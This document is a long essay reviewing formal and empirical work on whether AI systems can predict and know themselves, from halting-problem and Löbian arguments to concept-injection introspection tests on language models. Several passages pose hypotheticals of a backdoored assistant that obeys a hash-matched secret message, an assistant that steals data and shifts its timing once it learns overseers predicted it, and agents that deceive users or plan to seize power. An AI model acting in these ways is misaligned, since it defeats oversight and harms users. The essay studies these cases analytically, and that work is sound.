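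Lloyd himself supplies a counterexample. He and his wife used to have lunch at a restaurant in Santa Fe, where he would study the menu for a long time and then always order the half plate of chile rellenos. He felt that anything was possible until he chose, but his wife knew exactly what he would order. She presumably predicted it from his past orders rather than by simulating his brain, and he could have done the same.

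Some processes may have no such shortcuts. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to work through it in nearly full detail. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, contrast such processes with the orbit of a gas planet, which Kepler's laws predict well without tracking individual gas molecules. Wolfram suspected that human decisions are irreducible. Krumm and Müller conjecture that most processes have a related property, that a universal computer can typically reproduce their outputs only by some sort of step-by-step simulation, but they could not settle the conjecture.

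We therefore don't know whether an AI's decision to deceive someone could be predicted from a few facts, like the behavior of a gas planet, or only by running the whole computation. The decision might depend on something as simple as whether the user could check the answer, in which case a few experiments could predict it better than hours of simulation.

Lloyd mentions an extension of Turing's argument to predictors that are allowed some mistakes. Any given algorithm must still fail some fraction of the time, but better algorithms can keep lowering the failure rate. This is a problem for a proposal that requires certainty, such as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but it matters much less to a developer who only wants useful warnings.

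### When the agent is too big for its own memory

An agent also needs room to store its model of itself. The weights of a language model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each take up 1.12 trillion bits, or 140 gigabytes. The model reads text through its context window, the stretch of text it can work with at one time. If the window holds a million tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, each token carries at most 16.6 bits, so a full window carries at most about 16.6 million bits. The weights would fill the window about 67,000 times.

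The model could read its weights from a file a little at a time and keep notes, so it wouldn't have to fit them all in its context window at once. It could also read a compressed version, but even at 4 bits per weight, that would take about 17,000 windows. The weights also affect every word the model produces without passing through the window, so the model might have some self-knowledge without reading them.

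A language model cannot write a complete account of itself in its own context window. A description of *n* bits can distinguish at most 2<sup>*n*</sup> agents, so any summary that fits is equally true of a huge number of different networks. How much this matters depends on what the developer wants to know. An engineer can be confident that a bridge will carry a 40-tonne truck without a record of every rivet, and a short summary of a network might likewise be enough to predict how it will respond to most requests.

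Rare behaviour is hard for an agent to predict from a summary of itself, because summaries leave out whatever seldom makes a difference. An assistant could have an excellent short description of its own character that omitted a rule operating in one conversation in ten million, even if that rule was the exception its developer most needed to know about.

### Inputs the agent has not met

Some self-knowledge requires information about the world. Even if an assistant knows exactly how it would respond to any message, it can't predict what it will do next month by introspection alone, because that depends on which messages it gets.

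How far ahead it can see depends on the environment. In a chaotic one, small errors grow exponentially, which makes long forecasts very expensive. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, uses a standard formula for how long such a forecast stays useful:

*T* = (1/*λ*) log(*δ*/(*Cε*))

Here *ε* is the initial error, *δ* is the largest error the agent can tolerate, *λ* is the rate at which errors grow, and *C* is a constant. If errors grow tenfold every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the reliable forecast by only three days. Ganguly also argues, in a proof sketch, that no agent can work out for every environment how far ahead its predictions are reliable. An agent could still learn from experience that its weather forecasts are unreliable beyond ten days.

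Conditional questions don't require predicting the world. For example, a developer can ask what the assistant would do if it received a certain message, without predicting whether anyone will send it. But asking whether any message would make it misbehave requires a search over possible messages, which can be hopeless even with the assistant's full code.

For example, suppose a rogue employee has programmed the assistant to apply a cryptographic hash function to each message and to obey the sender if the result matches a stored value. Hash functions scramble text and are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, impractical to reverse. The assistant could read this code and understand that a secret message exists and that it would obey whoever sent it, but it would have no practical way to find the message. With a 256-bit hash, random guessing would take about 10<sup>77</sup> attempts.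 If training had instead spread a similar rule across billions of weights, the assistant might be unaware of the rule until the message came, like the model whose secret loyalty a password activates.

### Computers that predict each other

The theorems of Turing and Rice apply to Turing machines, a standard model of a computer. Wolpert's *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems* uses a broader definition of a computer that covers almost anything with inputs and outputs, including a person. Its results hold even for infinitely fast computers.

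The main proof needs only two computers, each of which outputs a single bit, 0 or 1, before noon. The first computer must predict the second's bit, and the second must give the opposite of the first's bit. If the first outputs *a* and the second outputs *b*, both are right only if *a* = *b* and *b* = 1 − *a*. No two bits satisfy both equations, so at least one of the computers will be wrong.

Two computers cannot each be infallible about the other. The proof requires very little beyond the computers being distinguishable, which means that any input to one could occur alongside any input to the other, so we can ask both questions. Even giving a computer the correct answer in advance, as part of its input, would not guarantee a correct output.

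Wolpert gets a result about a single computer by assuming that the universe could contain a copy of it. If the computer could infallibly predict any system, it and its copy could infallibly predict each other, which the proof rules out. Language models satisfy the assumption because developers routinely run many copies of the same network at once. So a model isn't guaranteed to always predict what another copy of itself will do, however fast its hardware.

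The theorem still allows a lot of accurate prediction, however. Wolpert gives an example in which one computer correctly predicts another, as long as the second does not also predict the first. A computer would also satisfy the theorem if it erred on one contrived question and answered every other question perfectly, which would be more than accurate enough for a developer worried about deception.

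### What the proofs leave open

A computer can sometimes predict a program's result without running the program. For example, a program might add up the whole numbers from 1 to a billion, one at a time. A computer can find the total in three steps of arithmetic instead of a billion, by adding one to a billion, multiplying the result by a billion, and dividing by two. Some writers take the halting problem to show far more than it does. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) concludes from it that digital computers are "inherently incapable of predicting the outcome of their algorithms before executing them".

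*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* makes a similar claim about AI, using the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI model will behave in irreducible and unpredictable ways. If a system is powerful enough, some questions about its possible behaviour have no general method of solution, but the behaviour we care about may still be predictable. For example, an ordinary laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, and we can still predict that its text editor will save a file when we click "save". Lloyd likewise writes that only some decisions must be unpredictable, though he adds that we can't always tell in advance which ones are.

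Melo and colleagues argue from Rice's theorem that if no method can check every possible AI, developers should build AIs that are easy to check. Developers could start with a few simple components that provably behave well, and combine them only in ways that provably preserve good behaviour.

An ordinary feedforward neural network, in which signals pass through a fixed series of layers, does a fixed amount of computation for each input, so it always stops. If its input is *L* bits long, we can in principle run it on all 2<sup>*L*</sup> inputs and check each output. Its alignment is therefore decidable, given a function that judges each output, but the check is as infeasible in practice as running an assistant on all 10<sup>500</sup> messages of 100 tokens.

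They propose a filter as a less demanding alternative. The system runs the judge function on each output before releasing it, and replaces any output that fails with a stock answer known to be acceptable. The guarantee covers every possible input, and no one needs to understand the network's weights. Some software already does this in a small way. If a network's output should be a probability, a final step can force it to lie between 0 and 1, whatever happened in the earlier layers.

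The filter's reliability depends on its judge function, and Melo and colleagues admit that defining one is the main difficulty. A function that checks whether a number lies between 0 and 1 is easy to write, but one that checks whether a reply is deceptive requires someone to specify what counts as deception, including misleading omissions and technically true statements.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues explained a further complication with agents in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of the same paper. An agent runs a model in a loop, feeding each output back in as part of the next input, and the loop might never end. A judge function that examines single outputs also does not assess the whole course of action. For example, ten bank transfers might each look innocent but together empty an account.

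Limiting the number of steps guarantees that the loop will end, which makes it possible in principle to check the whole run. They would also like an agent to have few enough possible final states, about 32, for human specialists to inspect each one. But they stress that a system whose alignment is decidable may still be misaligned and fail the check.

An agent built this way could be certain of some important facts about itself, such as that it will stop within 1,000 steps or that it will never send a message its filter rejects. But it would know these facts from its design, and anyone who had read the design would know them just as well.

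### A regress that proves too much

In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) set out to prove, without using contrary agents, that every agent has internal processes it is unaware of. They define awareness of something as observing it and modelling it predictively.

The first argument is that no process can be aware of itself. If it were, its awareness would be part of the process, so it would also have to be aware of that awareness, and so on forever. An agent with finite resources can't run an infinite chain of processes, because each one uses at least some minimum amount of resources.

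The worry about a regress seems very similar to the suspicion that a program can't contain its own text, which turned out to be mistaken. The regress starts only if each new level of awareness needs its own process, and one process can cover several levels. For example, a computer's task manager lists the running programs and the memory each one uses. The list includes the task manager itself, so no second task manager has to track the first.

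Even if the task manager doesn't model anything predictively, it could easily forecast that it will use 30 megabytes over the next minute because it used 30 megabytes over the last. Brcic and Yampolskiy also say that a model should be simpler than the process it represents. A simpler model can leave out a full account of itself modelling itself.

A weaker conclusion still holds. A process that tracks its every step must also track the tracking, so it never catches up. Brcic and Yampolskiy also assume that awareness can lag only a limited time behind the process itself, so their assumptions rule out this kind of complete self-monitoring, but not partial self-monitoring.

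Brcic and Yampolskiy's main theorem has the same weakness. They picture an agent's processes as dots, with an arrow from each process to every process it is aware of. If some dot has no arrow pointing to it, the agent is unaware of that process and the theorem holds. If every dot has one, the arrows must form a loop somewhere, because a finite agent has finitely many processes. For this case, they treat a connected group of processes as a single larger process, which they say can't be aware of itself. That step relies on the regress. They call their proof a sketch and leave open whether such loops can exist. Their conclusion is probably true of every real agent, but their argument doesn't prove it.

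### An outsider with slightly more computing power

Contrary can defy the prediction only because it can run its predictor and still have time to act. If the predictor is too slow for Contrary to finish running it before the deadline, Contrary can't find out what to defy. The same is true if the predictor is too powerful for Contrary to run at all. *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation* points out that an imaginary machine more powerful than any Turing machine could solve the halting problem for all Turing machines without contradiction, because it isn't one of them.

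Aaronson (2013) observes in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* that the arguments against perfect self-prediction don't rule out one agent, Alice, predicting another agent, Bob, if she has slightly more computing power than he does. In complexity theory, a single program that takes about *n*<sup>2.0001</sup> steps can simulate any program that takes *n*<sup>2</sup> steps. When the input size *n* is a million, that is about 0.14 percent more steps, ignoring constant factors.

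Alice has to keep her prediction from Bob until he has acted, since he might defy it. She can still prove afterwards that she knew what he would do. Aaronson suggests that she seal the prediction in an envelope, or publish it encrypted and release the key later.

He thinks the serious obstacle to predicting people is physical, because Alice may be unable to gather enough information about Bob's brain. This obstacle is much smaller for AI developers, who can copy every weight exactly, run the copy in a simulated situation, and see what it does before the original encounters the real one. An AI's difficulty in predicting itself therefore does not make it unpredictable to its overseers, who may be able to predict it better than it can.

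This is compatible with Melo and colleagues' remark that verifying a property of any finite computer takes a much larger computer, because the two claims concern different tasks. Aaronson's Alice predicts what Bob will do in one situation, which takes little more computation than Bob uses to do it. Melo and colleagues want to establish what a machine will do in every situation, and the number of situations grows exponentially with the length of the input. An overseer who wants to know whether an assistant would *ever* deceive a user faces the second task, where a little extra computing power hardly helps.

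Overseers also have to decide whether to tell an AI what they expect it to do. If they warn an assistant that it is about to mislead a customer, and it then tells the truth, their prediction turns out wrong but the customer gets an honest answer. But if an assistant plans to steal data on Tuesday and learns that its overseers have predicted this, it might wait until Wednesday.

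## Self-trust and approximate self-models in formal theory

The proofs about contrary agents rule out complete and certain self-knowledge, but an agent might still know itself approximately. Much of the theory of how well it could began with self-trust, an agent's justified reliance on the conclusions of its own present or future reasoning. An accountant who finds last year's total in her own handwriting uses it without adding up the column again, but an agent that reasons only by formal proof has surprising trouble relying on its own conclusions in this way.

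### Löb's theorem and the untrusted successor

Let T be a proof system, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic with the usual rules of logic. T trusts itself about a statement φ if it can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true". In 1955 Martin Löb showed that T can prove this only when it can also prove φ. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) summarizes the result as saying that a proof system cannot trust itself except when it already knows the answer.

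The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true".
2. Add to T the assumption that φ is false, and call the enlarged system T+. Since φ is false in T+, T+ proves that T does not prove φ.
3. If T does not prove φ, then assuming that φ is false cannot lead to a contradiction, because T could turn any such contradiction into a proof of φ. So T+ proves that T+ is consistent.
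4. By Gödel's result, T+ must be inconsistent.
5. The assumption that φ is false therefore does lead to a contradiction, so T proves φ.

Now suppose the controller of a dam may act only after proving in T that the action is safe. It wants to hand over to a faster successor that follows the same rule, and it reasons like this:

1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved in T that the action is safe.
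2. If T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.
3. So everything the successor does will be safe, and it is safe to hand over.

The controller can establish line 1 by reading the successor's code, but it cannot establish line 2 in general. By Löb's theorem, T can prove line 2 for a particular action only if T can prove that the action is safe, so the controller would have to check the successor's actions one by one in advance. Even that would fail for an unsafe action, such as opening every gate during a flood. Line 2 then amounts to the claim that T will never prove the falsehood that opening the gates is safe, and T cannot prove this about itself.

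In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed sequences of agents in which each agent must prove that creating its successor achieves the goal. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes this setting and calls the difficulty of such proofs the Löbian obstacle. The obstacle arises because the delegating agent wants to give general permission. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) contrasts this with accepting another agent's judgement about one particular action. To delegate, an agent has to affirm every judgement the other might make, and an agent that rewrites itself cannot even affirm that its reasoning before the rewrite was sound.

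If the controller reasoned in a stronger system, T plus the axiom that whatever T proves is true, it could approve a successor that uses T. But that successor could only approve one that uses a system weaker than T. An agent that started with ten such extra axioms could approve successors for ten generations, each able to prove less than the last, which is the opposite of self-improvement.

The problem also affects ordinary theories of knowledge. Many models in game theory and computer science assume that whatever an agent knows is true, and that the agent knows this about itself. If the agent can also form sentences that refer to themselves, Löb's theorem lets it derive any statement, including contradictions. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of belief have the same problem and offers two weaker logics that don't.

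Some self-trust is possible even in proof systems. ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, can prove that any given finite list of its own axioms is consistent, and can also prove that it can do this for every such list. Any contradiction in ZFC would use only finitely many axioms, so this comes close to a proof that ZFC is consistent. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a more practical approach that requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

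### Knowing a probability to any number of decimal places

An agent that assigns probabilities to sentences, instead of proving them, is less constrained. Suppose it assigns a probability P(φ) to every sentence φ, including sentences about P. We might want it to know those probabilities exactly, so that, for example, if P(φ) is at least 0.5, the agent is certain that P(φ) is at least 0.5.

A version of the liar paradox rules this out. Let G be a sentence that is true exactly when P(G) is less than 0.5. If P(G) is less than 0.5, the agent is certain of that, so it is certain of G and P(G) is 1, which is a contradiction. If P(G) is 0.5 or more, the agent is certain that G is false, so P(G) is 0, which is also a contradiction.

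In 2013 Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a slightly weaker principle. For any sentence φ and any rational numbers *a* and *b*,

if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P("*a* < P(φ) < *b*") = 1.

Whenever the agent's probability for a statement lies strictly between two bounds, the agent is certain that it does, but the principle does not cover a probability that falls exactly on a bound. The paradox then has the solution P(G) = 0.5. The agent is certain that P(G) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and between any closer bounds on either side of 0.5. However, it cannot tell whether P(G) is below 0.5, and assigns that a probability of one half.

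This is a very small loss of self-knowledge, because an agent that knows its own probabilities to a million decimal places knows them well enough for any practical purpose. Christiano and colleagues proved that a suitable assignment of probabilities exists, but no computer program could calculate it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* calls the principle a partial way around the Löbian obstacle.

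Reflective oracles make a similar compromise for programs. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can. A halting oracle, for example, can tell whether any ordinary program stops. It cannot do this for every program that consults the oracle, because such a program could look up the prediction about itself and do the opposite, as Contrary does with its predictor. Traditionally, theorists add a stronger oracle for those programs, then a still stronger one for programs that use the second oracle, and so on without end.

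A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that use that same oracle. The questions take the form "is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than *q*?" The oracle answers yes if the probability is above *q* and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly *q*, it may answer at random.

Suppose a program queries an oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 0.6, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either answer would be wrong if the oracle always gave it. The oracle may randomise only when the probability is exactly 0.6, and it can meet this condition by answering yes 40 percent of the time and no 60 percent of the time, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 0.6.

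Benja Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 that reflective oracles exist, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) recount in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. A year later, Jan Leike and colleagues showed that a program can approximate one by revising its guess for each question until it eventually settles on the oracle's answer. In general, though, nobody can tell when a guess has settled.

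### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that a computer could run, given enough time. The agent is designed to hold sensible credences (degrees of belief) about mathematical facts it has not yet worked out, including facts about its own credences.

"Logical Induction" treats credences as prices. A share in "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. An agent with a credence of 10 percent will buy or sell that share for 10 cents. Meanwhile, a slow theorem-prover settles one statement after another. The agent is a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits trading at its prices while risking only a limited sum.

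A share can also be about the agent's own prices. Take a sequence of statements φ<sub>1</sub>, φ<sub>2</sub>, φ<sub>3</sub> and so on, one per day, that a program can write out efficiently, and let P<sub>*n*</sub> be the agent's credences on day *n*. Choose bounds *a* and *b*, and margins δ<sub>*n*</sub> that shrink towards zero. The introspection theorem guarantees that there are errors ε<sub>*n*</sub>, also shrinking towards zero, such that on every day *n*:

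- if *a* + δ<sub>*n*</sub> < P<sub>*n*</sub>(φ<sub>*n*</sub>) < *b* − δ<sub>*n*</sub>, then P<sub>*n*</sub>("*a* < P<sub>*n*</sub>(φ<sub>*n*</sub>) < *b*") > 1 − ε<sub>*n*</sub>;
- if P<sub>*n*</sub>(φ<sub>*n*</sub>) is below *a* − δ<sub>*n*</sub> or above *b* + δ<sub>*n*</sub>, then P<sub>*n*</sub>("*a* < P<sub>*n*</sub>(φ<sub>*n*</sub>) < *b*") < ε<sub>*n*</sub>.

Suppose the bounds are 0.6 and 0.7 and the margin on day *n* is 1/*n*. On day 100 the margin is 0.01. If the agent's credence in that day's statement is 0.65, it lies between 0.61 and 0.69, so the agent gives a probability of more than 1 − ε<sub>100</sub> to "my credence is between 0.6 and 0.7". If its credence is 0.75, it gives that claim a probability of less than ε<sub>100</sub>. If its credence is 0.605, it is too close to the boundary and the theorem guarantees nothing. By day 1,000 the margin is 0.001, so the guarantee also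 covers a credence of 0.605.

The reason is roughly that traders could exploit an agent's ignorance of its own credences. If the agent's credence were 0.65 day after day, but it sold shares in "my credence is between 0.6 and 0.7" for 50 cents, a trader could buy one every day and collect $1 each time the theorem-prover proved the claim. The margins are needed because traders' strategies have to respond smoothly to prices, so a trader can't switch abruptly from selling to buying at exactly 0.6.

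The guarantee does not specify how small ε<sub>100</sub> is, and if ε<sub>100</sub> were 0.99, the result for day 100 would be nearly worthless. The guarantee also concerns long-run patterns, not single beliefs. An agent whose credences were all set to zero on day 23 would still meet the definition of a logical inductor, so an agent could be badly wrong about itself on one crucial day and still satisfy every theorem in the paper.

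Logical inductors also handle sentences like G. One example is the claim "on day *n*, my credence in this claim will be below 80 percent". As *n* grows, the agent's credence in these claims converges to 80 percent. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a very precise brain scanner asking how likely you are to give this very claim a probability below 80 percent at 10 o'clock tomorrow. If you become confident that you will, your confidence should fall, and if you become confident that you won't, it should rise. Your credence ends up so close to 80 percent that you can't tell whether the scanner will find it above or below.

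The agent's trust in its future beliefs takes a similar approximate form. Very roughly,

credence now in φ, given that credence later in φ will be above *p*, is at least about *p*.

If the agent learned that next year it would be more than 95 percent confident of some conjecture, it would become at least about 95 percent confident today, even if the conjecture had seemed unlikely before. It also doesn't expect its credence to drift in a predictable direction, because if it expected to be more confident tomorrow, it would already be more confident. Paradoxical sentences are an exception. If φ is true exactly when the agent's later credence in φ is below 0.5, then learning that this credence will be 0.5 or more correctly convinces the agent that φ is false.

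A logical inductor that reasons about arithmetic also comes to trust arithmetic, though it can't prove that arithmetic is consistent. It learns from experience that searches for a contradiction fail. It eventually becomes nearly certain that a program searching for a trillion years will find no contradiction, but it never becomes certain that none exists. This would help the agent in the earlier example, which stays honest unless it finds a contradiction in its own logical system. The agent could not prove that it would always be honest, but it could be almost sure of being honest for the next trillion years, which would probably be enough for its users.

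Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing resources, and it forms beliefs without making any decisions. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is.

### Trusting one's later choices

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) count a decision-making agent as trusting its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self, given the chance. The agent compares expected utilities and doesn't have to prove that its later self will be right. Stuart Armstrong had observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning of this kind, but he did not show that such agents would trust themselves.

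Their proofs, which they describe as sketches, concern agents that follow updateless decision theory. Such an agent acts as it would have wanted to commit to acting before it knew what situation it would face. In one version, it chooses a policy all at once, meaning a response to every possible observation.

This agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Suppose a robot can rewire its own circuits with a soldering iron. It could instead pretend to solder and then act exactly as the new circuits would have made it act. If the robot's reward depends only on what it does, and not on how it thinks, the two policies are equally good. However, the robot has worked out all its decisions in advance, so the proof does not address the harder problem of trusting a later self that knows or thinks more than it does.

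In another version, the agent chooses one action at a time, so its self-model matters. Suppose an experimenter offers it a red and a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and offers the buttons again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it presses red in the other round, red is worth $4 on average and green only $2, so it presses red. It may reason the same way in both rounds and get $5, in which case its self-model is accurate only because believing it led the agent to press red.

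An agent like this would gain by modifying itself to press green. To prove that an agent trusts itself, Demski and colleagues first assume that it faces no coordination problems of this sort. They admit this is unsatisfying because nearly all of the proof rests on this assumption. They then try assuming that the agent expects to do at least as well by leaving a later choice to its later self as by fixing that choice now.

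*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of research notes, relaxes this assumption to allow errors in the agent's knowledge of its future choice. If the resulting error in expected utility is at most ε, then no self-modification looks more than ε better to the agent than leaving itself unchanged. Errors in self-knowledge carry over to self-trust without growing, at least in this one step. To trust itself fully, the agent would have to learn from experience until ε reached zero.

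### An agent that predicts its own next action

Other researchers have studied how agents learn about themselves from experience. This work began with AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. It has no self-model because it treats itself as outside the world it predicts.

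In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI, which also keeps a set of hypotheses about its own policy. It uses them to predict its later behaviour, then takes the action that would be best now if that prediction were right. As it observes these improvements in its own behaviour, it learns to predict further ones. Under certain assumptions, its behaviour converges on AIXI's.

Self-AIXI has one model of itself and a separate one of its environment. Meulemans and colleagues merge the two. Their embedded Bayesian agents have hypotheses about whole universes, each of which describes both what the agent does and what happens around it. Averaging over these hypotheses, according to how likely each is, gives a single predictive model ρ that splits into two parts:

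- the self-model, ρ(next action | history so far);
- the environment model, ρ(next observation | history so far, next action).

Suppose an AI assistant thinks it is equally likely to be cautious or bold. A cautious assistant asks permission before 90 percent of risky actions, and a bold one before 30 percent. The assistant's self-model therefore predicts a 60 percent chance that it will ask next time. If it does ask, then by Bayes' rule the chance that it is cautious rises to 0.45/0.6, or 75 percent. The predicted chance that it will ask again also happens to be 75 percent.

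If a copy of the assistant is working elsewhere, the same evidence raises the predicted chance that the copy will ask permission. An agent that models itself separately from the world would miss this, because it would not treat its own actions as evidence about the rest of the world. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself, an embedded agent can treat its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate, and so cooperate without reading any code.

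Meulemans and colleagues show that the agent's predictions of both its actions and its observations converge on the true probabilities, provided that it gave the true universe some weight from the start. This condition, called a grain of truth, is hard to meet because the true universe contains the agent, whose actions depend on its hypotheses. Adding the agent's actual policy to those hypotheses changes its expectations, which may change its policy, and the new policy then has to be added too. Catt and colleagues left open whether Self-AIXI could meet the condition. AIXI is too complex to appear among its own hypotheses, and an AIXI-style agent that predicts its actions and observations jointly has the same problem.

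Reflective oracles avoid this circularity because the programs that use such an oracle can include agents that reason about those same programs. Meulemans and colleagues use them to build agents that have a grain of truth, and also offer their own alternative construction. These agents are idealisations, meant as a standard for judging real ones. But Meulemans and colleagues see a likeness to today's AI agents, since a language model that has learned to continue transcripts of actions and observations also predicts both.

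This self-model would not count as introspection in Song and colleagues' sense, because an outsider with the same hypotheses and the same record of the agent's behaviour would reach the same conclusions. Even if it converges, the self-model can still be badly wrong about rare events, such as the arrival of a secret password that the agent would obey.

These theorems also don't depend on whether the agent's values are good. A logical inductor has no values. An embedded agent that deceives its users for reward could learn to predict its own deceptions very accurately while continuing to deceive them. An agent that planned to seize power and trusted its later self to carry out the plan would have just as much self-trust as a harmless one.

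### When imperfect agents rewrite themselves

Everitt proved that self-modification is harmless for a perfectly rational agent that judges each rewrite by its current goals. If the agent always takes the best action and knows its environment, its later policies are never worse, on average, than its first. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if the agent falls slightly short of perfect rationality.

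In their model, the agent gets a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It values a reward one step later at γ times its full amount, where γ is a little less than 1, so the most it can hope for is 1/(1 − γ) in total. It chooses nearly optimally, in the sense that the value it expects falls short of the best possible by at most ε. After *t* steps in which it could modify itself, the value it then loses compared with its original policy can be as high as

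min(*ε*/*γ*<sup>*t*−1</sup>, 1/(1 − *γ*)).

With γ at 0.99, the agent can achieve at most 100. If ε is 0.01, it starts within one ten-thousandth of the optimum. The possible loss is only about 0.027 at step 101, but it rises to 1.5 at step 501 and reaches the full 100 by step 918. A more short-sighted agent can deteriorate faster. With γ at 0.9 and the same proportional error, it could lose everything by step 89.

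The deterioration comes from discounting. From the first step, a disaster 917 steps later is discounted to about one ten-thousandth of its size, so a rewrite that leads to it counts as an almost negligible mistake. An agent that couldn't modify itself and was within ε of the best in every situation would still be within ε when it reached that step, but a self-modifying agent may by then have rewritten itself into one that no longer tries to stay within ε.

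These losses are also averages, so they can stay small even if an agent fails much more severely in a rare case. With the same figures, the agent could rewrite itself to fail completely after an observation with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring, and its expected loss would stay below 0.01.

Tětek and colleagues also consider agents that choose perfectly but are slightly wrong about the correct utility function, the environment, or how much to discount the future. The possible loss from these errors can be large from the start, but it does not grow with time, because the agent never rewrites itself in a way it judges to be worse. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, an error of 0.01 in the utility function reduces the agent's total utility by at most 2 out of a possible 100, but an error of 0.01 in its predictions of the environment could reduce it by at least half.

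Poor self-knowledge seems to belong with the errors that grow. In this model, the agent can have mistaken beliefs about its surroundings and goals, but it is assumed to know what each new policy would do. If it misjudged how its rewritten self would behave, it would choose a worse rewrite than it could have, which is an error in choosing. Knowing that it makes such errors might not help the agent because, as Tětek and colleagues point out, any reasoning about its own fallibility would be subject to the same errors.

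The formula gives the worst case, and not every agent will do so badly. It assumes that the agent can rewrite itself in any way at any time, that rewriting has no direct effect on its rewards or surroundings, and that nobody can correct it. The last assumption makes a great difference. If an overseer restored the original version every 100 steps, and that version was still within 0.01 of the best each time, the possible loss under the same formula would stay below about 0.03 out of 100.

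## Whether language models can detect their own internal states

The agents in these theorems are idealised, but premise 3 of the objection is about real AI systems and assumes that their self-knowledge falls well short of accurate. This is easiest to test for present internal states. Experimenters can read a network's activations, and even change them while the network runs, so they know what a correct self-report would be, but they cannot look up a model's values in the same way.

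Just asking the model doesn't settle much, because it may only be imitating the way people talk about their thoughts.

### Four criteria

Lindsey, who works at the AI company Anthropic, counts a self-report as evidence of introspective awareness only if it meets four criteria:

1. Accuracy. The report describes the internal state correctly. Models often fail here, for instance by claiming knowledge they don't have.
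2. Grounding. The report depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different report. A model that calls itself a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) is right, but it may only be repeating something from its training.
3. Internality. The causal path from the state to the report stays inside the network. A model that rereads its last few sentences and concludes that bread is on its mind does not qualify.
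4. Metacognitive representation. The model registers that it is in the state before it reports it, instead of merely putting the state into words.

The last of these, metacognitive representation, is the hardest to establish. Lindsey imagines stimulating the neurons that make a model say "love", then asking what it is thinking about. The model begins with "I am thinking about", as it would anyway, and then says "love". Its report is accurate, but it recognised nothing about itself until the word appeared. Lindsey therefore asks whether the model notices an unexpected thought. Stimulating those neurons doesn't in itself make the model more likely to say "yes", so a model that answers correctly must have taken some further step. He regards this as indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation and doesn't claim to have shown one directly.

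### Planting a concept

His method, concept injection, works like this:

1. The experimenter sends the model the request "Tell me about bread" and records its activations at one layer just before it replies. She does the same for many other words and subtracts their average. The result, *v*, is a list of numbers that represents what is distinctive about bread.
2. In a new conversation, she tells the model that she can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so in half of the trials.
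3. She asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. While the model processes the question and writes its answer, she changes its activations at that layer from *h* to *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength of the injection.
4. She asks the same question with no injection, to see how often the model raises a false alarm.

The word "bread" appears nowhere in the conversation, so the model can't identify the injected concept by reading the text. A trial counts as a success only if the model claims to detect something before it mentions the concept, because after that it could infer the injection from its own words.

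One of the vectors came from text in capital letters. When it was injected, Claude Opus 4.1 immediately replied that it noticed an injected thought, and connected the thought with loudness or shouting. In a test with 50 randomly chosen words, the model detected and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials. None of the production models in the study falsely reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection.

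The 20 percent figure is for the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, and the best strength. It also depended on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 replies suggested introspective awareness. Abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" worked better than other words. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best, but among the other Claude models success did not closely follow general ability. Lindsey ran these tests before Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released, so they cover only models from 2025 and earlier.

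A run of 100 trials is also too short to show that false alarms are rare enough for practical use. A model with a 3 percent false alarm rate would still have about a 5 percent chance of producing none in 100 trials. If the same model detected 20 percent of tampering, and someone tampered with 1 conversation in 1,000, it would raise about 150 false alarms for every real detection.

### Detecting a concept without naming it

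Researchers outside Anthropic can't inject concepts into Claude, so they have repeated the experiment on models with public weights. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, two of the largest open models. They excluded incoherent replies, which strong injections often cause. At the best layer, 53.9 percent of Qwen's remaining replies and 31.7 percent of Llama's reported an injection. Neither model produced a false alarm in trials without an injection, of which there were 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

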